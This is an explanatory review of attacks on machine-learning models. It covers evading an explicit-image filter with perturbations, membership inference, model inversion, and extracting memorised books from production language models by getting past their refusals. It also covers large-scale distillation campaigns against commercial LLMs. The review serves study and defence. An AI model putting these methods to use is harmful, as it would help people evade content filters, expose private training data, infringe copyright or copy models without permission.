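A limit on pixel changes, such as 8/255, is a convention that lets researchers assume an altered image keeps its true label. Someone trying to get a prohibited picture past a filter only needs viewers to recognise the content, so they can alter the picture far more. Experiments that allow only tiny changes may therefore overstate the effort needed to evade such a filter.

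Debenedetti and colleagues tested a commercial detector of sexual images with 200 pictures. It was much harder to fool than their laboratory models, probably because it accepts only whole-number pixel values, so the attack could not measure very small improvements. With changes of 32/255 per pixel value, four times the usual limit, RayS needed a median of 172 flagged queries and the modified version needed 79. The changes were noticeable, but the pictures remained explicit, which is all an evader would care about. The test is one of the larger ones on a commercial system, since earlier label-only studies had tried between three and five images.

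Real attackers may not use these methods. Suya and colleagues cite Apruzzese and colleagues' analysis of actual attacks, which found that attackers prefer low-effort methods that are easy to automate, and that they judge a method by the total effort it takes. The number of queries is only part of that effort.

In other fields, attackers cannot make small numerical changes. A malicious program must still run after the attacker alters it, and a spam message must still make sense. Suya and colleagues see little evidence that an attacker can use comparisons on image classifiers to choose which method to adapt for malware. Keeping changes tiny matters most when people will also inspect the input and might notice tampering, as with the altered stop sign that Papernot and colleagues' network classified as a yield sign.

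## What the outputs reveal about the training data

An attacker with output-only access can also try to learn about the records in the target model's training set. Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a record the attacker already holds was in that set. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients will react to a drug. An attacker who finds out that an acquaintance's record was in the training data learns that the acquaintance has cancer, even though the model does not diagnose anyone.

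Most tests for whether a record was in the training data rely on overfitting. A model usually fits its training records more closely than other records of the same kind, so it tends to classify the training records correctly more often and with more confidence. How much an attacker can learn from this depends on what they have for comparison.

### Shadow models

The attacker doesn't know any of the target's training records, so they have no examples of how the target's scores differ between those records and others. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) addresses this with shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains. Because the attacker knows each shadow model's training records, they can query it with those records and an equal number of others, then label the resulting scores "in" or "out".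 They train a separate classifier to tell the two apart and apply it to the target's scores for the record in question.

Membership inference with shadow models requires labelled data that resemble the target model's training data, because each shadow model needs its own training set. The classifier that infers membership also uses the record's true label, since high confidence in the right class is different evidence of membership from high confidence in a wrong one.

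Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 shopping histories. Each history recorded which of 600 products a customer had bought, and the models sorted customers into 100 types. Half of the records used to test the attack were from the training set. For the median customer type, 94% of the records that the attack identified as part of the Google model's training set were in it, compared with 74% for Amazon's model. The attack missed few of the training records for either model.

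They also tried the attack without any real data. The attacker starts with a random shopping history, changes some of its entries, and keeps the changes if the target's score for a chosen class rises. Once the target is confident, the attacker labels the history with that class and uses it to train the shadow models. The target therefore both guides the search for inputs and provides their labels. With such records, the attack was still 90% accurate against Google's model. Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *ML-Leaks*, report an average of 156 queries per record, so a set of 10,000 records would take about 1.6 million queries. Shokri and colleagues warn that the search may fail for high-resolution images.

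Salem and colleagues then removed most of the original requirements. On CIFAR-100, one shadow model worked as well as ten: 95% of the records flagged as members were members, and the attack found 95% of all members. In a second version, the attacker trained the shadow model on text from online newsgroups and attacked the same image classifier, and the figures fell only to 94% and 93%. The attack still works because the classifier that judges membership receives only the three highest scores, in order of size and without class names. A confident model produces a similar pattern of scores for newsgroup posts and photographs. In a third version, the attacker trained no models and applied a threshold to a simple statistic, such as the highest score.

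The CIFAR-100 target was easy to attack because it classified only 22% of new images correctly. When Salem and colleagues retrained it with dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly deleting connections during training, the figures for the attack with one shadow model dropped to 61% and 60%. The target's accuracy on new images hardly changed.

### A test that takes one query

When the service returns only labels, the simplest test is to send the record once and call it a member if the target classifies it correctly. Let $a_{\text{train}}$ be the target's accuracy on its training data and $a_{\text{test}}$ its accuracy on new data. If half of the candidates are members, the test is right with probability

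$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}}}{2}$$

Suppose a membership test labels a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. For a model with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy, the membership test is 60% accurate on equal numbers of members and non-members. It identifies every member, but it also mislabels 80% of non-members as members.

Real attackers seldom have a pool of candidates in which half are members. If a share $\pi$ of them are members, the share of positive calls that are correct is

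$$\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of members that the test flags, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-members that it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are members. The test flags all 100, along with 7,920 of the 9,900 others, so only 1.2% of its positive calls are correct. Someone who believed one of these calls would almost always be wrong.

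The attacker also has to know the record's true label $c(x)$. The target can't supply it, because if the attacker took the target's answer $f(x)$ as the true label, every record would count as correctly classified. An attacker who knows the person concerned may also know the label, such as which operation a patient had. Otherwise they need a human annotator or another model to supply it, although they need only one label per candidate, not a whole labelled dataset.

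### Distance to the boundary as a substitute for confidence

The one-query test treats all correctly classified records alike. To separate them, the attacker can measure how far each one lies from the boundary between classes. For logistic regression, Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out that this distance contains the same information as the score:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{|w \cdot x + \beta|}{\|w\|}$$

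In a linear classifier, a record's distance from the boundary is the size of its log-odds divided by the length of $w$. In the two-feature classifier with weights 1 and −1 and intercept 1, the point $(0,0)$ has log-odds of 1 and lies 0.71 from the boundary, while $(1,0)$ has log-odds of 2 and lies 1.41 from it. Because the length of $w$ is the same for every record, ordering the records by distance also orders them by confidence. Deep networks have no such exact rule, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested whether the relationship holds well enough there to be useful.

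They measured the distance with HopSkipJump, a label-only search for adversarial examples, and called a record a member if its distance was above a threshold. They set the threshold with a shadow model, assuming that the attacker knew the target's architecture and the kind of data it was trained on. For data other than images, they added random noise to the record up to 10,000 times and counted how often the label stayed correct. The table shows each test's accuracy when half of the candidates were members.

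| Data | One query | Scores | Labels only, many queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping histories | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Places visited | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

Withholding scores therefore gave these models little protection. MemGuard, a defence that adjusts a model's scores to hide membership without changing the predicted label, reduced the score-based attack to guessing but had no effect on the tests that used labels.

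The search on images needed about 2,500 queries per record to match the score-based attack, but label-only tests beat the one-query test by four percentage points with fewer than 100 queries. Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimate that 2,500 queries would cost 25 cents. That is a small sum for someone interested in one person's record, but checking a million records at that price would cost $250,000.

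Most of the targets were heavily overfitted. For example, the one-query success rate of 83.5% on CIFAR-100 means the model was 67 points more accurate on its training images than on new ones. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that a smaller accuracy gap between training and new images does not always mean less leakage. When they trained a CIFAR-10 model on slightly shifted copies of each image, its accuracy on new images rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, and the gap narrowed. The score-based attack became weaker, but an attack that queried the target with shifted copies became stronger, because the model had also fitted the shifted versions of its training images.

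*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2020) introduced a similar boundary test that requires neither the true label nor a shadow model. It measures the distance an input must move before the target changes the label it first gave. To choose a threshold, Li and Zhang measured this distance for 100 images of random noise, which cannot be members. On their most overfitted CIFAR-10 model, the average distance was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members.

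Li and Zhang measure success by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. With 131 queries per record, the boundary test reached 0.82 on this model.

In their other attack, the attacker trains a copy on the target's labels for images of the right kind, then calculates the copy's error on the candidate record. The copy was not trained on the target's training records, but it tends to make smaller errors on them because it has learned some of the target's behaviour near them. This attack reached an AUC of 0.94 on the same model and needed no further queries for new candidates. However, it needs the candidate's true label to calculate the error, and the one-query test alone reached 0.815, which implies a gap of 63 points between training and test accuracy.

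The distance measurements can also be unreliable. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that earlier tests failed to find the best boundary point for more than half the records. The search starts from a random image, so the same record can look like a member in one run and a non-member in another.

### Why researchers now look at rare false alarms

Average accuracy can hide the difference between a dangerous attack and a useless one. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One determines with certainty whether 0.1% of people were in the training data and guesses about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anybody.

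They found a similar problem in a common test that classifies a record as a member of the training set if the target model's loss (its error on that record) is below a fixed threshold. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy, the test was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test ranks as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. The test could therefore identify some non-members with confidence, but not members.

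A fixed threshold fails because records differ in difficulty. A clear picture of a frog gets a low loss from almost any competent model, whether or not it was in the training set. Carlini and colleagues therefore designed LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, which judges each record against itself. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without it. For each one, they convert the score for the record's true class to log-odds, which roughly follow a bell curve. They then compare how likely the target's value $t$ is under the two curves:

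$$\Lambda = \frac{P(t \mid \text{trained with the record})}{P(t \mid \text{trained without it})}$$

Suppose the values of $t$ average 4 with the record in the training set and 1 without it, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the target's score is 0.982, then $t$ is 4, a value about 90 times as likely if the record was in the training set than if it was not. For an easy record, both averages might be 4, and the same score would not indicate whether the record was used.

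The next table compares LiRA with earlier attacks. "Members found" is the share of members that each attack identified while wrongly flagging at most one non-member in 1,000.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, average accuracy | CIFAR-10, members found | CIFAR-100, average accuracy | CIFAR-100, members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Original shadow-model attack | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
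| Separate threshold for each record (2019) | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The 2019 attack has the lowest average accuracy but is second best at reliably finding members. LiRA's positive calls also remain more reliable than those of the other attacks when members are rare. If 1% of candidates are members, about 46% of LiRA's positive calls on CIFAR-10 would be correct at this setting. At a stricter setting that flags one non-member in 100,000, LiRA still found 2.2% of members, and about 96% of its positive calls would be correct.

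LiRA needs scores, the record's true label, and a labelled dataset similar to the target's for training shadow models. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 at six minutes each, or about 26 hours if trained one after another. A version that needs less computation trains shadow models only on data without the record, so the attacker can prepare them in advance. It found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack.

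Label-only tests have not matched this. Carlini and colleagues left open whether such tests could succeed at low false-positive rates, and *OSLO* (2024) reports that existing ones perform poorly at those rates and usually need many queries. The success rates in the table of label-only tests are averages over balanced sets, so they don't show that an attacker could be confident about any particular person.

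### Language models

Using an attack like LiRA on a large language model would require training many models of similar size. According to *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025), the computation that shadow models require limits how practical such attacks are, especially against large targets. Measuring an attack's success is also difficult because, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), researchers often cannot train enough models to estimate how many members the attack finds at a low false-positive rate.

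In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether the weak results on language models were due to weak attacks. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models for each target. When the target was trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. It did not rise steadily with model size, as a model with 85 million parameters was the most vulnerable and one with a billion was among the least vulnerable.

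Training on a text more than once made the attack clearly more effective. For a model with 44 million parameters, the attack's AUC was 0.62 after one pass over the whole dataset and 0.74 after two passes over half of it. The attacker could read the model's loss on each text and train shadow models on data from the same source. Someone who sees only generated text has much less information, so ordinary users of a service would probably do no better than these results.

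Some earlier papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 for tests that need much less compute. Hayes and colleagues explain that these papers used texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. A test can score well on such a set by detecting newer subjects and dates. In controlled comparisons, the lower-compute tests often did little better than guessing.

*Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier label-only tests, which use only generated text, worked well on data used to fine-tune a model but poorly on data from its main training. A language model sees each text in its huge main dataset only a few times, so it responds in nearly the same way to texts it was trained on and texts it wasn't. The paper's proposed test, PETAL, estimates the probabilities that the service doesn't return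 from how close in meaning the model's generated words are to the real ones. On five open models, PETAL did about as well as advanced tests that had access to those probabilities. This is a modest achievement if those tests are themselves weak when the member and non-member texts are properly matched.

*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) notes that label-only tests have so far checked the membership of single samples. The paper also uses only generated text, but it tests for the membership of entities, which it describes as closer to real privacy and copyright concerns. Membership may be easier to detect for an entity than for a sample, since information about one entity can occur in many texts.

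### Whether a test can prove that a text was used

Authors and publishers who sue AI companies want to show that a model was trained on their work, and a number of papers propose membership tests as evidence. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, showed one way a defendant could respond. Tests that correctly flag a member of the training data often also flag close neighbours that were not in it. The defendant can demonstrate this in court, and the test then shows at most that the model has memorised something similar.

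*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that convincing evidence that a model was trained on a given text requires a low false-positive rate, meaning a low chance that the test would flag the text if the model had been trained without it. Measuring that chance would require training the model again without the text, probably many times. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and could not afford the training anyway.

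The usual comparison texts do not reliably show whether a model was trained on a particular article. Texts written after the training cutoff differ from earlier ones in ways unrelated to whether they were in the training data. Unpublished drafts of the same article seem to be a better comparison, but publishing the final version may have changed other texts in the training data. If other websites quoted the article, the model could have learned its wording from them without being trained on the article itself.

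Zhang and colleagues don't claim that proof is impossible. One of their solutions is for the publisher to add a random nine-digit number to each article before it goes online. The publisher later ranks the true number among the possible alternatives by the model's loss. If the model never saw the number, every rank is equally likely, so with $N$ possible numbers

$$P(\text{rank} \le k) \le \frac{k}{N}$$

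If a publisher adds a number chosen at random from a billion possibilities to its text, and the model's losses later rank that number in the top 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. Nobody has to retrain the model, but the publisher must have added the number in advance, and a service that returns only text doesn't give the losses needed for the ranking. Watermarks in the published text also require preparation. A third method is to get the model to reproduce a long passage, which it would almost certainly not do by chance. This needs no preparation, but it works only for text the model has memorised.

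### What model inversion returns

Unlike membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training set, model inversion tries to produce an image of a class, such as one person in a face-recognition system. For faces, the attacker searches among the outputs of a generator trained on public pictures of faces, so that every candidate looks like a face. Changing pixels freely until the target returned the right label would probably produce meaningless noise, since many such images receive a label.

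An attacker who sees only labels can start from a generated face that receives the wanted label, try small variations, and move away from those that change the label. This leads towards faces well inside the class, where the target model would be confident. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022) reports results close to those of the best attack with full access to the target's parameters. Its attack also did far better than an earlier one that could see scores but made worse use of the extra information, as happened with targeted adversarial examples.

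Other attacks use the target's labels as training data. In *Unstoppable Attack* (2023), the attacker sends public images to the target and trains a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on the images and the returned labels. The attacker can then generate an image for any of those labels. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023), Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues used a generator to help train substitutes for the target, then attacked the substitutes with methods that require a model's parameters. They report an improvement of more than 15% over the previous best label-only attack on every benchmark they tried. Both attacks need public images similar enough to the private training images.

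None of this recovers a particular training record. Shokri and colleagues state that model inversion does not produce an actual member of the training set. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) explains that exact recovery from labels is hard because many different inputs share one label. An attacker who knows only that the answer was "dog" cannot tell which dog was in the input, so the attacker tries to produce a representative input. Much of the realistic detail in the result, such as skin texture or lighting, comes from the public generator and may not match any photograph in the private data.

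When an attack recovers a typical member of a class, the harm depends more on what the class represents than on whether the attack returns a real record. A typical member of the class "dog" is harmless, but if the class is one person, a typical member is a likeness of that person, and the attacker may not care that no such photograph exists.

### Memorised books

Language models can return actual training records because they generate text and sometimes repeat what they have memorised. Researchers usually measure this by giving a model 50 tokens from a known training text and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites Nasr and colleagues, who extracted verbatim training data from early versions of ChatGPT in 2023. The 2026 paper investigates whether commercial models still return long passages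 after their developers have added safeguards.

In August and September 2025, researchers tested four models through the providers' ordinary interfaces, which returned text but no scores. They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and checked whether it continued the text roughly correctly. If it did, they kept asking for more until the model refused, the book ended or the query budget ran out. They measured how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only long, nearly word-for-word passages. The table gives their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

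| Model | Attempts needed to get past safeguards | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | none needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | none needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure shows that the researchers extracted less of the book from it than from the other models, but not that it had memorised less. Each figure comes from a single run with settings chosen separately for each model, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the results to compare the models' overall risk.

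This book was also an extreme case. The researchers mainly chose books that an earlier study had found to be highly memorised by an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. They tried eleven copyrighted books, and most experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text. However, they obtained nearly all of two copyrighted books and two older public-domain books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They told the providers in September 2025, and the procedure still worked on some systems three months later.

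To extract memorised text this way, an attacker needs the opening of the text but no labelled data or shadow models. But Ahmed and colleagues could check the output against the original books. Someone trying to recover a private document would find it much harder to tell memorised sentences from invented ones.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a text could be extracted from a language model and how well membership inference worked on it. The two attacks apparently pick up different aspects of memorisation, which may help explain why nearly complete books could be extracted although membership results for language models were weak. A provider therefore cannot treat a low score on one attack as evidence of safety against the other. Repetition may also explain part of the difference, since a famous novel probably appears many times in web data, in whole or in quotations,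 while the models were trained only once on most of the texts in the membership experiments.

Extraction has already come up in court. Ahmed and colleagues report that the judges in two US cases about training on books noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works. A German court found that both the reproduced text and the memorised version inside a model can be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues' paper appeared in January 2026.

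## Copying language models by training on their answers

A copier can train a rival model on a language model's answers, a process called distillation, even when those answers repeat nothing from the target's training data. The copier usually wants a model that does the same kinds of work well, so accuracy matters more than fidelity to the target, and few copiers try to reproduce its mistakes.

### What a text teaches

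A label from a ten-class classifier carries at most 3.32 bits of information. A token from a language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens can carry up to 15.6 bits, and a 2,000-token answer can carry up to about 31,000 bits. Real text carries far less, because a reader can guess much of a sentence from its start.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, so a 2,000-token answer gives the copy 2,000 predictions to practise, while an image classifier returns only a label. An attacker copying an image classifier also has to find the images, whereas a language model can write the questions as well as the answers. For *Alpaca* (2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford gave an OpenAI model 175 examples written by people and had it produce 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500. The shortage of suitable inputs that limited the copying of medical image models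 is therefore a much smaller problem for language models.

Written reasoning adds intermediate steps to an answer. A model trained only on "$17 \times 24 = 408$" is not shown how to calculate the product. If the answer also contains $17 \times 20 = 340$, $17 \times 4 = 68$ and $340 + 68 = 408$, each step is an easier problem, and the same method works for other numbers. Longer reasoning also includes examples of checking a result or abandoning a failed approach.

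OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* notes that a model can also learn from another model's judgements about which answers are better. The copier's model writes several answers and the target grades them, so the target again serves as a labelling oracle. Training then makes the copier's model more likely to produce answers like those that received high grades. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of from examples.

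### Training without the scores

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), where a small "student" model learned from a larger "teacher" model's scores. For language models, let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the answer. Let $F(v \mid x, y_{<t})$ be the probability that the target gives to token $v$ at position $t$, and $G$ the copy's probability for the same token. A copier who sees every probability can minimise

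$$L_{\text{scores}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} F(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\ln G(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A copier who sees only the text minimises

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln G(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the target at some point gives "so" a probability of 0.7 and "therefore" 0.3. A copier who can see the scores gets both numbers at once, but a single answer contains only one of the words. If the service picks tokens according to the target's probabilities, about 30 of every 100 answers will use "therefore" at this point, give or take five. The text loss then equals the score loss on average, so the copier gets the same information with more noise and needs more examples. If the service always picks the most likely token, every answer will use "so" at this point, and the copier can't tell from the answers that "therefore" had a probability of 0.3.

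Any language model can train on another model's text, but a copier can use the other model's scores directly only if both models divide text into the same tokens. Most commercial services also return few scores or none, so copiers of language models normally work from text alone.

### Copies that learned the style

After Alpaca, several groups trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

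In tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, however, the copies closed little or none of the gap between their starting model and ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout, and the crowdworkers often missed that the content was wrong. Starting from a larger model improved the copies, but adding more imitation data barely helped.

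Gudibande and colleagues also found that narrow imitation worked. When they trained a copy on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in one factual test, the copy's score on that test rose. Their negative result therefore applies to copying a general assistant from conversations that cover many topics with few examples of each. It is weaker evidence that copying a single skill from many examples would fail.

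### What written reasoning changed

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes six smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The training used only text. DeepSeek owned R1, so this was ordinary, permitted distillation.

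The table gives the results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

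All the students learned from the same teacher and the same examples, but the largest Qwen model solved two and a half times as many competition problems as the smallest. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples. That version scored 47.0% on AIME, while the version trained on R1's examples scored 72.6%. For a model of this size, copying a stronger model's reasoning worked much better than trial and error, at least with the amount of training DeepSeek tried.

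*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) needed far fewer examples. The researchers collected 59,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model, selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 56.7%. Part of the gain came from a technique that makes the model reason for longer. Without that technique, the model scored 50.0% when trained on the selected 1,000 examples, 53.3% when trained on all 59,000, and 36.7% when trained on 1,000 picked at random. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 50.0% and 53.3% is one problem.

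A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen's main training, on trillions of tokens, had already included a great deal of reasoning, and that the examples prompted the model to use it. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) supports this. A Qwen model trained on reasoning that ended in wrong answers was only 3.2% less accurate than one trained on correct reasoning. Shuffling or deleting the steps lowered accuracy much more. The student apparently learned from the examples how to organise a long argument, and most of the mathematics came from its earlier training.

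*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that models with up to three billion parameters did not consistently benefit from training on long reasoning or on a stronger teacher's answers, and did better with shorter, simpler examples.

These results conflict less with the 2023 study than they seem to, because the later students started from much stronger models and were trained on a narrow set of skills, mostly mathematics and code, where writing out long reasoning helps. Nobody showed that a few thousand examples could teach a model facts missing from its earlier training.

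### Hidden reasoning and visible answers

Commercial developers now usually withhold the full reasoning and show customers a summary. OpenAI tested how well this protects against copying in a study published in November 2026. It trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the exact reasoning, and the other from what a customer sees: final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of tools such as a code editor.

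The student trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than the other student. After both went through reinforcement learning, it was ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing tested, and the other student did better with less, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of offensive cyber skills.

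The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. A copier with enough computing power for reinforcement learning could make up for much of what it loses by not seeing the hidden reasoning. OpenAI also has a reason to want its protections to look worthwhile, although it published a result that partly counts against them.

The accusing companies worry that a copy will learn the teacher's skills without its safeguards. This is plausible, since a student trained on helpful answers to programming questions has few refusals to imitate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. It gives no figures for this, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effect is or how strong the student was to begin with.

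### What the American companies allege

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all complained publicly of large-scale copying in February 2026. In a letter to a US House of Representatives committee on 12 February, OpenAI warned of DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI added that Chinese developers had moved from collecting reasoning to longer processes of generating data, cleaning it and then training on preferences between answers.

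Google reported on the same day that a single campaign had sent over 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Its complaint extended beyond China; according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google attributed such attempts to companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

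Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The company said DeepSeek had targeted Claude's reasoning and used Claude to grade answers, while the other two had concentrated on programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

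In April, ASIS International reported on a White House memo that accused China of a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic's September report put Alibaba's total at over 151 million exchanges between May and July, which partly overlaps the earlier period. It also counted over 23 million from Moonshot in those three months, 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days, 3.4 million from Zhipu (also called Z.AI) in 17 days, and 400,000 from Xiaomi in 20 days.

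Not every exchange in these counts is a training example, since Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. They then kept at least some of the exchanges for training, which gave them questions from real users, the in-distribution inputs that copiers of image models often lack. Some of those requests contained passwords, personal data or government records, and Anthropic thinks the customers probably did not know where their data went.

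### The advisory and OpenAI's report

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI joined the accusation with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. They add that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

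Some details of the advisory are puzzling. It says that DeepSeek took data from twelve or more American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its models R1 and V3. The American models include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September. R1 had already come out in January. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but they do not say so, and that would not explain how DeepSeek took data from Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot supposedly exploited, although OpenAI had published it for anyone to download and use.

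The advisory also states that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign, published the same month, names only its Opus models. These problems make the advisory unreliable on which model was trained on which other model's answers, but they do not refute the main charge, which also rests on the companies' separate evidence.

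OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, the company saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that related activity involved over 15,000 users and that OpenAI stopped it by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether everyone involved was working together.

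Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that OpenAI gave no success rate and called the attempts "not necessarily successful". The number of requests was much smaller than Anthropic's totals, but s1 improved a model with 1,000 examples. The operators would have collected that many examples if one request in sixteen had worked.

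### What 16 million exchanges cost

Neither the accusers nor the accused have published what the exchanges cost. Assume that each answer was 2,000 tokens long and that the service charged $25 per million tokens of output. Then 16 million exchanges cost

$$16{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times \frac{\$25}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$800{,}000$$

This is 5 cents per exchange, slightly more than the cost of a human label for one CIFAR-10 photograph. The next table applies the same price to Anthropic's other counts.

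| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Cost at 5 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | before 23 February 2026 | 150,000 | $7,500 |
| Moonshot | before 23 February 2026 | 3.4 million | $170,000 |
| MiniMax | before 23 February 2026 | 13 million | $650,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | $605,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | $1.2 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | $7.6 million |

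The true figures could be several times higher or somewhat lower. A programming task may require sending a lot of code with each request, and 10,000 tokens of input at $5 per million doubles the price per exchange. Flat-fee subscriptions could have made the exchanges cheaper. The copier must also pay for training.

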